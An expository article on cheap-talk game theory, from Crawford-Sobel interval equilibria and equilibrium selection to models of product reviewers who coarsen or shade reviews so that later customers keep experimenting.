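# Noisy cheap talk when a sender wants later receivers to experiment

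## Cheap talk between one sender and one receiver

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that binds nobody, cannot be checked by an outsider, and affects payoffs only through what the listener does after hearing it. In a product review, for example, the reviewer has used the product, the reader has not, and only the reviewer's own interest stops her from writing whatever she likes. Economists have studied such messages formally since the early 1980s, mostly to find out how much information can pass between people whose interests partly conflict. One branch of that work concerns reviewers and advisers who also care about later readers, and who may want the next reader to try something at an expected loss because the trial will inform the rest. The theory of such advisers builds on a simpler case in which one sender knows something and writes a message, and one receiver reads it and acts.

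### Beliefs, messages and equilibrium

The sender's private information is what she knows and the receiver does not, such as a job applicant's knowledge of her own ability. The receiver has only a belief, expressed as a probability, which she revises by Bayes' rule. Suppose a product is either good or bad, and the receiver starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is good. A good product pleases 80% of its users and a bad one pleases 30%. If the receiver learns that one user was pleased, she divides the probability that the product is good and pleases the user (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40) by the total probability of a pleased user (0.40 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55), which gives a new belief of 0.73. If she learns instead that the user was displeased, her belief falls to 0.22. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by how likely each piece of news is, equals her initial belief of 0.5. Information can raise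 or lower a receiver's belief but does not change it on average, so a sender cannot make receivers more optimistic on average if they understand how she chooses her words.

That last condition matters because the reader usually sees only the message, not the experience behind it, so she has to apply Bayes' rule to the sender's habits. If pleased and displeased users both write "worth a look", the phrase leaves her belief at 0.5. Sending the same message after different experiences is called pooling.

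An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for the sender and one for the receiver, that neither has a reason to change. Economists here use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, defines by three requirements. The sender picks a message that is best for her given how the receiver will respond. The receiver picks an action that is best for him given his belief. The receiver's belief after any message that the sender actually uses follows from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule.

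Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate the idea with a worker, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and thinks Sally's ability is equally likely to be high or low. It wants to match the job to her ability. In their first example, Sally wants the same match, since the wrong job would bore her or wear her out. She truthfully tells Rayco her ability, and Rayco believes her without costly proof such as a degree. Neither could do better by acting otherwise.

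In their second example, the demanding job pays more and Sally wants it whatever her ability. A low-ability Sally would now claim high ability, so the claim carries no information and Rayco relies on its initial odds. With Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, Rayco gives her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. The high-ability Sally also loses, because although she would tell the truth and Rayco would want to act on it, a low-ability Sally would copy anything she said.

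In a babbling equilibrium, messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has one, including the first Sally example, where talk could have worked perfectly. If Rayco ignores Sally's messages, she loses nothing by sending ones unrelated to her ability, and Rayco is then right to ignore them.

### A sender with a fixed bias

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case between full agreement and hopeless conflict, and most later work on cheap talk starts from it. In the textbook version, the state of the world θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees θ and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action a. The receiver wants a to equal θ and suffers a loss of (a − θ)². The sender wants a to equal θ + d and suffers a loss of (a − θ − d)², where d is a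 fixed positive number called the sender's bias. Both know d. For example, the sender could be a division head who reports to headquarters on how much money a project needs, and who always wants a little more than headquarters would grant if it knew the facts.

If the receiver took every report at face value, the sender would report θ + d and get exactly what she wants. A receiver who expects this might subtract d from each report, but then the sender would add another d. As Farrell and Rabin point out, the sender would respond to any fixed discount by exaggerating by the same amount. Talk between the two can still be useful, because a message can be meaningful without being precise.

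In an example from Wolitzky, the state is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the sender's bias is 3/16, so when she sees 0 she wants an action of 3/16. If the receiver believes all reports, the truth gets her 0, which misses by 3/16, while a claim of 1/4 overshoots by only 1/16. She therefore lies, and full truth-telling is not an equilibrium. Suppose instead that the four states are equally likely and the sender can say only "zero" or "more than zero". The receiver responds to "zero" with 0 and to "more than zero" with 1/2, the average of the three remaining states. The sender who sees 0 can no longer exaggerate slightly. She must choose between missing by 3/16 and overshooting by 5/16, so she tells the truth. At the three higher states she also tells the truth, because she prefers 1/2 to 0.

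When states are discrete, full truth-telling is possible if neighbouring states are at least 2d apart, because the smallest exaggeration then overshoots the sender's preferred action by at least as much as the truth falls short of it. When θ can be any number between 0 and 1, the sender can exaggerate by less than 2d, so full truth-telling fails for every positive d.

The sender can still convey coarse information. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the range from 0 to 1 splits into intervals, and the message reveals only which interval contains the state. For any two actions that the receiver sometimes chooses, there is one state at which the sender is indifferent between them. She prefers the higher action at every higher state and the lower action at every lower state, so the states that lead to a given action form an interval. The number of intervals is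 also finite. At the state where the sender is indifferent, her ideal action and the receiver's both lie between the two actions. These ideals are d apart, so the two actions are at least d apart, and only a finite number of such actions can fit between 0 and 1.

The indifferent sender also fixes the sizes of the intervals. Consider a boundary t between a lower interval of width w and an upper interval of width v. Told "lower", the receiver picks the middle of that interval, which is t − w/2. Told "upper", she picks t + v/2. The sender at the boundary wants t + d. She is indifferent only if her ideal lies halfway between the two actions, that is, if

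v/2 − d = w/2 + d, and so v = w + 4d.

Each interval is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. A sender at the boundary between two intervals wants the receiver to act as if the state were higher than it is. She is deterred from sending the upper message only because it covers so many high states that the receiver's response would overshoot the action she wants. Messages at the top of the range are therefore the vaguest, even though the conflict of interest is the same size in every state.

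With N intervals the widths are w, w + 4d, w + 8d and so on, and they have to add up to 1. That gives a lowest width of

w = (1 − 2dN(N − 1)) / N,

which must be positive. The largest N that passes is ½(√(1 + 2/d) − 1), rounded up to a whole number, a formula that *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses as a ceiling against which to measure how much language models reveal when their instructions put them in the sender's position.

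With a bias of 1/20, three messages are possible because 2 × 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.6 is less than 1, but four are not because 2 × 0.05 × 4 × 3 = 1.2 is greater than 1. With three messages, the lowest interval has a width of 0.4/3, or 0.133, and the next two have widths of 0.333 and 0.533, so the boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467. A sender who sees 0.133 should be indifferent between the two lower messages. She wants an action of 0.183, and the messages lead to actions of 0.067 and 0.300, each 0.117 away.

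| Messages in use | Interval widths | Receiver's actions | Receiver's average loss | Sender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| 3 | 0.133, 0.333, 0.533 | 0.067, 0.3, 0.733 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |

The receiver's average loss is the uncertainty that remains after reading the message. The sender bears the same loss plus d², here 0.0025, because the action is on average d lower than she would like. If she could commit to telling the truth, her average loss would be only 0.0025, about a seventh of her loss in the best equilibrium. She would therefore promise to be honest before seeing the state, but break the promise once she had seen it. Because the receiver knows this, the messages stay vague, and both have higher average losses than they would if the sender were honest.

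Communication deteriorates quickly as the bias grows. Three messages require a bias below 1/12, two require a bias below 1/4, and at 1/4 or above only babbling is possible. Even at d = 0.01, the sender can use at most seven messages, and the top one covers more than a quarter of the range.

### Several equilibria at once

All three rows of the table are equilibria of the same game, with the same preferences and the same bias. Each holds because the two parties expect it to. If the receiver is prepared to distinguish only two kinds of message, the sender gains nothing by refining her language, and a receiver who hears only two kinds has nothing finer to respond to. The pattern is general: if an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with each smaller number, down to babbling. (The original proof that these equilibria exist contained errors. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum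 to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

Some of the multiplicity is harmless because the equilibria differ only in the words used for the same meaning. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, compare this to calling a white house *blanche* in Paris and *biały* in Warsaw, when the same houses count as white in both cities. Multiplicity is a problem when equilibria differ in how states map to actions, as the rows of the table do. A theory that allows both three useful messages and no communication predicts little without a reason to prefer one of these outcomes.

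Most applied work assumes the equilibrium with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel argued for it because, before the sender learns the state, both parties expect to do better with it than with any other equilibrium. The last two columns of the table show this for a bias of 1/20. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, did not find this argument compelling, because the sender speaks after she has learned the state, and at some states she would prefer less communication. For example, with a bias of 1/20, a sender who sees 0.45 wants an action of exactly 0.5, which she gets under babbling, while the three-message equilibrium gives her 0.3.

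The standard methods for ruling out implausible equilibria don't help either. They restrict what a receiver can believe after hearing a message that nobody was expected to send. In cheap talk, a babbling sender can choose at random among all the available messages, so no message is unexpected.

Chen and colleagues proposed a different test, "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if the sender who sees the lowest state, 0, does at least as well by going along with it as by proving what she saw. Since every sender wants to push the action upwards, a claim to have seen the lowest state is about the only one a receiver has little reason to doubt. With a bias of 1/20, this sender wants an action of 0.05, and proof would get her 0, which is 0.05 too low. Babbling gives her 0.5 and the two-message equilibrium gives her 0.2, so in both she would rather prove the state. Only the finest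 equilibrium, with three messages, passes, because it gives her 0.067, which is closer to her ideal than 0 is.

In general, the lowest sender wants to break away exactly when the lowest interval is wider than 4d, which is also exactly when another interval fits.

The test relies on a proof that nobody can give, so it is unclear why real senders and receivers should respect it. Chen and colleagues offer a justification. They suppose either that there is a small chance that the sender is honest and the receiver credulous, or that lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. If higher states also go with higher messages, the equilibria approach ones that pass the test as these disturbances shrink to zero. Gordon and colleagues reach the same result without either assumption. They require only that both parties respect a shared ranking of messages, so that "excellent" never signals something worse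 than "good". Players then reach the finest equilibrium if they repeatedly discard strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. They also reach it if they repeatedly adjust to each other's last move. In that equilibrium the sender uses only the highest messages available, which fits the common experience that references and reviews are full of superlatives.

These are good reasons for choosing the finest equilibrium in this model, but they don't automatically carry over to other models. Farrell and Rabin describe a variant in which Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing and would most like Rayco to hire her as a manager before she tells. An equilibrium in which she reveals everything exists, but it requires Rayco to interpret "I refuse to say" as a statement that one particular task is the right one. That is absurd, so the babbling equilibrium looks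 like the better prediction here. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to extend the test of Chen and colleagues to cheap-talk games in general.

The model ends when the receiver chooses a and both parties take their losses, so nobody learns anything from her action. Much of the later literature keeps this feature even when it adds more rounds. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026) let the same expert and decision-maker meet repeatedly, but each meeting concerns a new, unrelated problem, and the truth about the old one comes out whatever the decision-maker chose. By contrast, a reader deciding whether to buy an unfamiliar product learns something she can pass on only if she buys it. A sender who cares about later receivers then has a reason to steer her even when the two of them have identical tastes. The sender's bias is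 no longer a fixed number like d, since it depends on how much those later receivers still stand to learn.

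## Why a sender wants the next receiver to experiment at a loss

In *Designing Social Learning*, Smirnov and Starkov (2025) modelled such a sender as a customer who has bought a product and is about to review it for later customers. They first set out the idea in a 2020 draft, *The Limits of Social Learning*. Bénabou and Vellodi (2025) independently arrived at almost the same model in *(Pro-)Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure*.

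### The market

A seller offers one product at a fixed price c. The product is either good or bad, and no customer knows which. Buyers get an average utility of H from a good product and L from a bad one, where L < c < H. Individual experiences vary around these averages, so a buyer can have a bad experience with a good product, or the reverse. Better experiences are relatively more likely with a good product, so the higher a buyer's utility, the more likely she thinks it is that the product is good.

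Customers arrive one at a time, and each goes through the same steps:

1. She reads all earlier reviews and forms a belief p that the product is good.
2. She either buys at price c or leaves for good with a payoff of 0.
3. If she bought, she experiences a utility s and revises her belief.
4. She then writes a review for the customers who come after her. A customer who did not buy writes nothing.

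The review is cheap talk. The first customer is a sender and the second is her receiver, who becomes the next sender if she buys.

When a customer decides whether to buy, she considers only her own payoff. She expects a utility of pH + (1 − p)L and buys if this is at least c, which means that her belief must be at least

p̄ = (c − L) / (H − L).

Suppose H = 3, L = 0 and c = 1, so the buying cutoff is 1/3. On average, a good product then brings a net gain of 2 and a bad one a net loss of 1, so a customer who thinks the product has a 1/3 chance of being good expects to break even.

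After her purchase, the customer knows something that the record of reviews doesn't contain. Her private belief is

b = p·f_H(s) / (p·f_H(s) + (1 − p)·f_L(s)),

where f_H(s) and f_L(s) are the likelihoods of her experience with a good and a bad product. In the example, utilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 4. Suppose the first customer starts with a belief of 0.5 and gets a utility of −2.5. That experience is only 0.47 times as likely with a good product as with a bad one, so her private belief falls to 0.321. The public belief is still 0.5 and stays there until she writes something. Her review then moves it to a new value, m, which depends on what she writes and on how readers interpret it.

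If the public belief falls below the cutoff, the next customer doesn't buy and has nothing to report. The customer after her sees the same record and doesn't buy either, so the market shuts down. A bad enough review therefore ends all learning about the product, even when later purchases might have shown that the review was wrong.

### Working back from the third customer

The sender and receiver conflict only if there are at least three customers, because with two, nobody comes after the second to learn from their trial. Suppose there are three and the first has bought. Starting with the last customer is easiest.

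The third customer buys if her belief is at least p̄. She is the last customer, so what she learns from the product can't help anyone else.

If the second customer bought, she now wants to help the third. If the second customer's private belief is at least p̄, she thinks the third should buy. The third applies the same cutoff to her own belief, so a truthful report leads her to make the choice the second would make for her. The second therefore has no reason to mislead her.

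The second customer has no strong reason to be precise either. The third customer buys whether the report is 0.6 or 0.9, and if the third customer ignored reviews, the second would gain nothing by writing an honest one. Bénabou and Vellodi assume that the second customer reveals everything, and justify this by adding small random shocks to customers' payoffs. Her exact belief then sometimes affects the third customer's choice, so full honesty is strictly better for her than any alternative.

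Honest reporting at this stage doesn't correct an earlier distortion. If the first customer has led the second to an inflated belief, the second combines that belief with her own experience and passes the result on in good faith, so the error reaches the third customer.

The first customer has to take all of this into account. Let m be the belief that her review produces in the second customer. If m is below p̄, neither of the others buys, and the first customer's payoff from the review is 0. If m is at least p̄, the second customer buys, and the payoff is

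V(m | b) = [bH + (1 − b)L − c] + [b(H − c)·P_H(m) − (1 − b)(c − L)·P_L(m)].

The first bracket is the second customer's expected net gain and the second bracket is the third's, both calculated with the first customer's belief b. P_H(m) and P_L(m) are the probabilities that the third customer buys when the product is good and when it is bad. The first customer weights both gains equally. She has already made her own purchase, and the seller pays her nothing.

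Once the second customer has decided to buy, m affects only the third customer's payoff. The third customer buys if the second customer's utility reached some threshold t(m), which is lower if the second customer started out more optimistic. In the example, a starting belief of 1/3 puts the threshold at 1.5, halfway between the averages for good and bad products. A starting belief of 0.5 lowers it to about −2.2, so the third customer would buy even if the second had a rather bad experience.

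### Given a purchase, the truth is best

Suppose that the second customer is going to buy anyway. The first customer would then like her to hold the correct belief, m = b. To see why, raise m slightly. The threshold t falls slightly, and the third customer now buys in a few cases in which she previously wouldn't have, namely those in which the second customer's utility was almost exactly t. The effect on the first customer's payoff is

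∂V/∂m = −t′(m)·[b(H − c)·f_H(t) − (1 − b)(c − L)·f_L(t)].

By definition, a third customer whose information starts from m is indifferent at the threshold, so that

m(H − c)·f_H(t) = (1 − m)(c − L)·f_L(t).

Using this to replace f_H(t) gives

∂V/∂m = −t′(m)·(c − L)·f_L(t)·(b − m)/m.

Since t′(m) is negative, the factor multiplying (b − m) is positive. The payoff therefore rises with m when m is below b and falls when m is above b, so it has a single peak at the truth, m = b.

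The reason is that the third customer has to decide which experiences justify a purchase. If m is too high, she accepts too many and sometimes buys when the first customer, who is better informed, would advise against it. If m is too low, she misses purchases she should have made. Bénabou and Vellodi obtain the same result in their version, where L is 0 and H is 1, so the cutoff is the price.

### At the cutoff, a trial is worth having

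Now take a first customer whose private belief is exactly p̄. She expects the second customer to break even, so the first bracket of V is zero. The definition of the cutoff also implies that p̄(H − c) equals (1 − p̄)(c − L), since both are (H − c)(c − L)/(H − L). What remains is

V(m | p̄) = (H − c)(c − L)/(H − L) × [P_H(m) − P_L(m)].

This is positive whenever p̄ ≤ m < 1, because the third customer is more likely to buy a good product than a bad one. With m = 1/3 in the example, she buys a good product 64.6% of the time and a bad one 35.4%, which gives 2/3 × (0.646 − 0.354) ≈ 0.195.

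That amount is the option value of the second customer's purchase. Without a trial, the third customer would have a belief of 1/3 and would break even whether she bought or not. With a trial, she can buy only if the news is good. The second customer gets none of this benefit, so she ignores it when deciding whether to buy.

The option value is largest when the third customer could easily decide either way. At a private belief of 0.5, truthfully reported, she would gain 0.5 by buying without further information and 0.549 if she could first read about another trial, so the trial is worth 0.049 to her. At 0.8 it is worth about 0.0003, because almost no experience would change her mind. The first customer therefore has the most to gain from another trial when beliefs are near the point where the second customer would stop buying.

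### The conflict region

Because V changes continuously with b, a payoff that is positive at the cutoff is still positive slightly below it. There the first customer wants a purchase that she expects to be a loss for the person who makes it. She can't get it with the truth, since a second customer who knew the truth would refuse. The least distorted belief that still leads to a purchase is m = p̄, and with m = 1/3 the payoff in the example is

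V(1/3 | b) = 4.646b − 1.354.

It is 0.195 at the cutoff and reaches zero at b = 0.291. For private beliefs from about 0.291 up to 0.333 (the conflict region), the first customer would rather the second mistakenly believed 1/3 than knew the truth.

The customer who got a utility of −2.5 is in this region. At her private belief of 0.321, she expects the second customer to lose 0.038 by buying. If the second customer buys with a belief of 1/3, the third gains 0.174 on average. Their combined expected gain is 0.137, which is more than the zero they would get after an honest review.

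The next table gives the first customer's payoff for several private beliefs and several beliefs that she might produce in the second customer.

| First customer's private belief | Payoff if m is below 1/3 | Payoff if m = 1/3 | Payoff if m = 0.5 | Payoff if m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.425 | −0.606 | −0.794 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.054 | −0.195 |
| 0.333 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.005 |
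| 0.50 | 0 | 0.969 | 1.049 | 1.003 |

At a belief of 0.20, the sender wants the market to close. If the third customer started from the correct belief, another trial would still be worth 0.039 to the third customer, but the second customer would lose 0.4. At 0.50, an honest review is best for everyone, and exaggeration only makes the third customer careless. At 0.30, the sender wants to mislead the second customer slightly. If the review left the second customer with a belief of 0.5, the third would be so easily persuaded that the trial would do more harm than good, and an honest review that ended the market would be better.

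The smallest useful lie reduces accuracy only slightly. If a customer with a private belief of 0.30 could get the second customer to buy while knowing the truth, her payoff would be 0.044 instead of 0.040.

A planner who cared equally about the remaining customers would also want the second customer to buy in this region. Economists call this problem "incentivized exploration", and study how a platform or authority might solve it by controlling what people are told or recommended. Bénabou and Vellodi describe their reviewers as, in effect, small planners who cannot set the reporting rule in advance, as a real planner could. The first customer can therefore wish to mislead with complete goodwill, because she would accept a small expected loss for one stranger in exchange for a larger expected gain for another.

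The size of the region depends on how much a single trial reveals. The same calculation with different standard deviations, starting from a public belief of 0.5, gives these results:

| Standard deviation of utility | Option value at the cutoff | Conflict region | First customers who end up in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.099 | 0.312 to 0.333 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.195 | 0.291 to 0.333 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 0.364 | 0.257 to 0.333 | 6.8% |
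| 1 | 0.578 | 0.216 to 0.333 | 2.7% |

When experiences are very noisy, another trial teaches the third customer little, and the region is narrow. When they are precise, another trial is worth a lot and the region is wide, but the first customer's own experience has usually settled the question already, so she is seldom in it. Outright conflict is therefore uncommon in all four cases. But it also changes how much customers outside the region can communicate, because the second customer can't tell from a message whether its writer is in the region.

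### Selfish when buying, altruistic when writing

The argument so far depends on a customer who ignores others when she buys and thinks only of others when she writes a review. Smirnov and Starkov describe her as putting her own well-being first and the warm glow from helping others second. She gives up nothing for strangers, but neither an honest nor a dishonest review reduces her own well-being, so the warm glow determines what she writes.

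They defend the assumption by saying that people seem to behave this way. Reviewers often say in surveys that they write to help other consumers, while shoppers appear to choose products for their own use. Bénabou and Vellodi also appeal to this behaviour and add two other arguments. One is that the assumption keeps reviewers as close as possible to the planner in earlier research, which makes it easy to see what changes when ordinary people replace the planner. That is a good reason to study the case, but it isn't evidence that real customers behave this way.

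Their other argument treats the three customers as one person at three dates. She cares only about the present when she acts, but is patient when she decides what to remember. She might then play down a bad first experience so that her later self will try again. For example, someone who disliked her first dance class might prefer to remember it as passable. On this reading, the conflict comes from ordinary present bias and doesn't require anyone to be altruistic.

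One objection to the original interpretation is that people who care about strangers when they write may also care about them when they buy. March and Ziegelmeyer (2016), in *Altruistic Observational Learning*, model people who value their own payoff plus a fraction α of everybody else's when they act. In their laboratory experiments, participants made more informative choices when others could learn from them, at least when doing so reduced their own payoff only slightly.

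The objection is strongest in the conflict region, where the theory depends on people being selfish. In the main example, the second customer's expected loss in that region is at most about 0.126 on a product that costs 1, so people who will accept small losses to inform others should accept this one.

Suppose the second customer gives the third customer's payoff a weight of α when she decides whether to buy. If α is 1, she wants exactly what the first customer wants, so she buys at any belief above 0.290 and the first customer can tell her the truth. If α is one half, she buys at any belief above about 0.308, and the conflict region shrinks to less than half its original width.

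The first and second customers still disagree for any other α below 1. At the second customer's new cutoff, her own expected loss equals α times the third customer's expected gain. The first customer counts that gain in full, so for her the purchase still has a surplus of (1 − α) times the gain, and she would also want the second customer to buy at slightly lower beliefs.

The customers can also disagree without changing their values between buying and writing a review. Suppose each customer always gives her own payoff a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of one half. When the first customer writes her review, her own payoff is already settled, and she gives the other two customers' payoffs equal weight. When the second customer decides whether to buy, her own payoff is still at stake and counts for twice as much as the third's. The two disagree about the purchase even though their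 preferences are identical and stable. Smirnov and Starkov's draft attributes the noise in reviews to an "inconsistency in altruism", but the milder condition that people care more about themselves than about strangers is enough.

Assuming that customers are completely selfish when they buy therefore affects the size of the conflict more than its existence. It simplifies the calculations, because every customer then has the same cutoff p̄, however many others are still to come.

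### When later customers would learn anyway

The first customer's wish to mislead also depends on the assumption that somebody has to buy the product for anything more to be learned about it. Suppose instead that an independent laboratory will test the product before the third customer arrives and publish a result exactly as informative as a buyer's experience, whether or not the second customer buys. For simplicity, suppose this result replaces the second customer's review.

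The third customer's expected gain is then the same function of m as before, but she receives it even if the second customer stays away. The second customer's purchase adds only her own expected gain or loss. The first customer wants that purchase if b is at least p̄, which is exactly when a truthfully informed second customer would buy. She also wants the third customer to interpret the test from the correct starting belief, and an honest review achieves both aims.

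For the customer with a private belief of 0.321, honesty now gives a payoff of 0.175, all of it from the third customer's use of the test. If she persuaded the second customer that the probability was 1/3, the second would lose 0.038 and the third would do very slightly worse, so her payoff would be 0.137. Misleading the second customer gave her the same 0.137 in the original market, but honesty gave her nothing. Honesty gives her more now because it no longer prevents the third customer from learning.

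Bénabou and Vellodi point out more generally that full honesty would be optimal if later customers received and shared information regardless of what their predecessors chose. They use this point to distinguish their model from the standard theory of herding, in which people imitate one another's choices. In that theory, each person receives private information before she acts, whatever the people before her did, and others see her action but not her information. In the review model, a customer has nothing of her own to report until she has bought the product, and the next customer reads her report instead of inferring her information from her purchase.

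## How noise spreads to messages on which both sides agree

With H = 3, L = 0, c = 1, σ = 4 and a starting belief of 0.5, only 6% of first customers fall in the conflict region. A first customer with a private belief above 1/3 wants the second customer to buy and to know the truth, and the second customer wants the same. They still can't communicate precisely. In equilibrium, every such first customer sends a message that covers a range of private beliefs, whether her own is 0.34 or 0.9.

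### The weakest recommendation

Suppose at first that every customer reports her private belief exactly and that readers take the reports at face value. Everyone in the conflict region then claims 1/3, the smallest exaggeration that still leads to a purchase. Smirnov and Starkov call this message the "most cautious recommendation to buy".

The second customer can work out that nearly all the people who claim 1/3 are in the conflict region, where the average private belief is 0.313, because hardly any first customer has a private belief of exactly 1/3. A customer who realizes this forms a belief of 0.313 and refuses to buy, which defeats the senders' purpose.

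The message can work only if customers with better experiences send it too. By Bayes' rule, the receiver's belief after a message is the average private belief of everyone who sends it, and here that average must be at least 1/3. If customers with beliefs as low as 0.291 send the message, customers with beliefs up to 0.372 must send it too. Those between 0.333 and 0.372 are about as numerous as the customers in the conflict region, and their average belief of 0.353 raises the overall average to 1/3.

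These extra senders do not want to mislead anyone. A first customer with a private belief of 0.36 would like the second customer to believe 0.36, but after the message the second customer believes 0.333. The first customer sends it only if the next stronger recommendation would overstate her belief by too much.

### From one range to the next

The customer at the top of the first range, with a private belief of 0.372, must be indifferent between the weaker message and the next recommendation, and this determines how strong that recommendation has to be. If she strictly preferred the weaker message, customers slightly above her would prefer it too, and the range would extend further. If she strictly preferred the stronger one, customers slightly below her would switch to it.

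Her payoff is highest when the second customer's belief is correct, and it falls as that belief moves away from the truth in either direction. The weaker message leaves the second customer with a belief of 0.333, which is below the truth. The only other belief that gives her the same payoff is above the truth, at 0.413 in the example. Either message gives her a payoff of 0.373, while an accurate one would have given her 0.378.

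At 0.413, the first customer's expected gain from choosing the stronger message equals her expected loss. The second customer buys whichever message she chooses, but the stronger one makes the third customer easier to persuade. The third customer's probability of buying a good product rises from 0.646 to 0.797, and her probability of buying a bad one rises from 0.354 to 0.532. The extra good purchases are worth 2 × 0.372 × 0.151, or about 0.112, to the first customer. The extra bad ones reduce her payoff by 0.628 × 0.179, which is also about 0.112.

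The second recommendation now has the same problem as the first. It is supposed to leave the receiver with a belief of 0.413, but the least optimistic customers who send it have a private belief of 0.372. To bring the average up to 0.413, customers with beliefs up to 0.453 must send it too. It understates the belief of the customer at 0.453, so the third recommendation must overstate it, and so on up the scale.

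In general, let Δ₁ be the lowest private belief at which a customer recommends the product, let Δ₂, Δ₃ and so on be the later boundaries, and let eⱼ be the receiver's belief after the j-th recommendation. An equilibrium has to satisfy three conditions:

- V(e₁ | Δ₁) = 0, so that the customer at the lowest boundary is indifferent between recommending the product and closing the market.
- V(eⱼ | Δⱼ₊₁) = V(eⱼ₊₁ | Δⱼ₊₁), so that each customer at a later boundary is indifferent between the messages on either side.
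- eⱼ is the average private belief between Δⱼ and Δⱼ₊₁, and e₁ is at least p̄.

Together with the single peak of V at the truth, they imply the order that Smirnov and Starkov derive:

Δ₁ < e₁ < Δ₂ < e₂ < Δ₃ < …

Continuing the calculation in the example gives five recommendations.

| First customer's message | Her private belief | Receiver's belief | Share of first customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not buy | below 0.291 | below 1/3, no purchase | 13.4% |
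| Recommendation 1 | 0.291 to 0.372 | 0.333 | 12.3% |
| Recommendation 2 | 0.372 to 0.453 | 0.413 | 15.0% |
| Recommendation 3 | 0.453 to 0.543 | 0.498 | 17.7% |
| Recommendation 4 | 0.543 to 0.654 | 0.597 | 20.2% |
| Recommendation 5 | above 0.654 | 0.742 | 21.4% |

The top range closes the system. The customer at 0.654 is indifferent if the strongest recommendation leaves the receiver with a belief of 0.742, and 0.742 is also the average private belief of everyone above 0.654. (The two agree to three decimal places. A starting belief very slightly different from 0.5 would make the match perfect.)

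About 87% of first customers send one of the five recommendations, and all five recommendations are less precise because of a conflict that involves 6% of first customers. Bénabou and Vellodi call this a "ripple effect" on the higher types. The lost precision doesn't inflate beliefs on average, since each recommendation overstates the private beliefs of some senders and understates those of others. For example, a customer at 0.36 seems less enthusiastic than she is because customers at 0.30 use the same words.

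Each sender loses little. A customer whose private belief is 0.9, but whose belief the receiver takes to be 0.742, loses less than 0.004 out of a payoff of 3.4. Smirnov and Starkov conclude from the interval structure that coarse categories, such as one to five stars, transmit nearly all the information that can get through. Adding free text would help little unless the categories were too coarse.

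### Why exact reports can't take over higher up

It may seem that the ranges could stop at 0.372, with one recommendation covering private beliefs from 0.291 to 0.372 and every customer above that reporting her own belief. Customers above 0.372 have no reason to mislead the second customer, and none of them would want to change her report.

The customers just below 0.372 would break this arrangement. One with a private belief of 0.37 gets 0.365 from the weak recommendation, which gives the receiver a belief of 0.333. If she claims a belief of 0.372, she gets 0.370, because the receiver's belief is then almost right. Every customer with a private belief above 0.352 does better with that claim than with the weak recommendation. Once these customers switch, those who still send the weak recommendation have an average private belief of about 0.32. The second customer then stops buying after a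 weak recommendation, so the customers in the conflict region must also find another message.

The argument holds wherever the exact reports begin. If they start at some belief r above a pooled range, the pooled message leaves the receiver with a belief strictly below r, so customers just below r would rather claim r. The same argument applies if customers report exactly up to r and those above r share a message. That message would overstate the belief of a customer just above r, so she would claim r instead.

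The only remaining possibility is that reports are exact all the way from the buying cutoff to 1. But then customers in the conflict region would claim to be exactly at the cutoff, and the second customer would no longer believe that claim. So reports can't be exact on any stretch of private beliefs above the cutoff.

### A finite number of ranges

Bénabou and Vellodi turn this reasoning into a theorem in *(Pro)-Social Learning and Selective Disclosure*, the online appendix to their article. In their notation, the buying cutoff is the price, c. They assume that every buyer can write a review and that the first customer sends whichever of the messages in use gives her the highest payoff. (The printed condition has "argmin" where the argument requires a maximum.) Their Theorem C.1 states that, in every equilibrium, the private beliefs that lead the receiver to the same belief form an interval,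 and that finitely many such intervals cover the private beliefs from c to 1.

The proof starts at the lower end of the conflict region, which the appendix calls q_min and which is 0.291 in the example. Below q_min, the first customer prefers to end the market in every equilibrium.

The second recommendation can't leave the receiver with a belief only just above the cutoff c. If it did, the first range would end even closer to c, and it would also have to begin very near c for its average to be at least c. But a customer just below the start of that range would have a belief high enough in the conflict region to gain strictly from recommending the product, so she would recommend it too. The first range therefore has to be wide enough to include everyone who wants to make the first recommendation, plus enough better-informed optimists to make it credible.

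The rest of the proof is constructive. With the stopping point stated more carefully than in the appendix, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Choose a candidate q, at or above q_min, for the lowest private belief that leads to a recommendation. Calculate the average of all private beliefs above q. If the customer at q would still gain by sending a message that left the receiver with this average, no range starting at q can make her indifferent, and the candidate fails.
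2. Otherwise, extend the first range upwards from q until its average makes the customer at q exactly indifferent to closing the market. Call its upper end q₁.
3. Find the belief above q₁ that gives the customer at q₁ the same payoff as the first message, and extend the second range until its average equals that belief.
4. Repeat from the new boundary. The candidate succeeds if the last range ends exactly at 1.

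In the example, the first step rules out every q above 0.316, and most candidates between 0.291 and 0.316 fail later. With q = 0.300, for instance, the first range ends at 0.531. The customer at 0.531 would be indifferent only if the next recommendation left the receiver with a belief of about 0.74. But even if everyone above 0.531 sends that recommendation, their average private belief is only 0.66. The customer at 0.531 therefore strictly prefers the stronger recommendation, so q = 0.300 fails.

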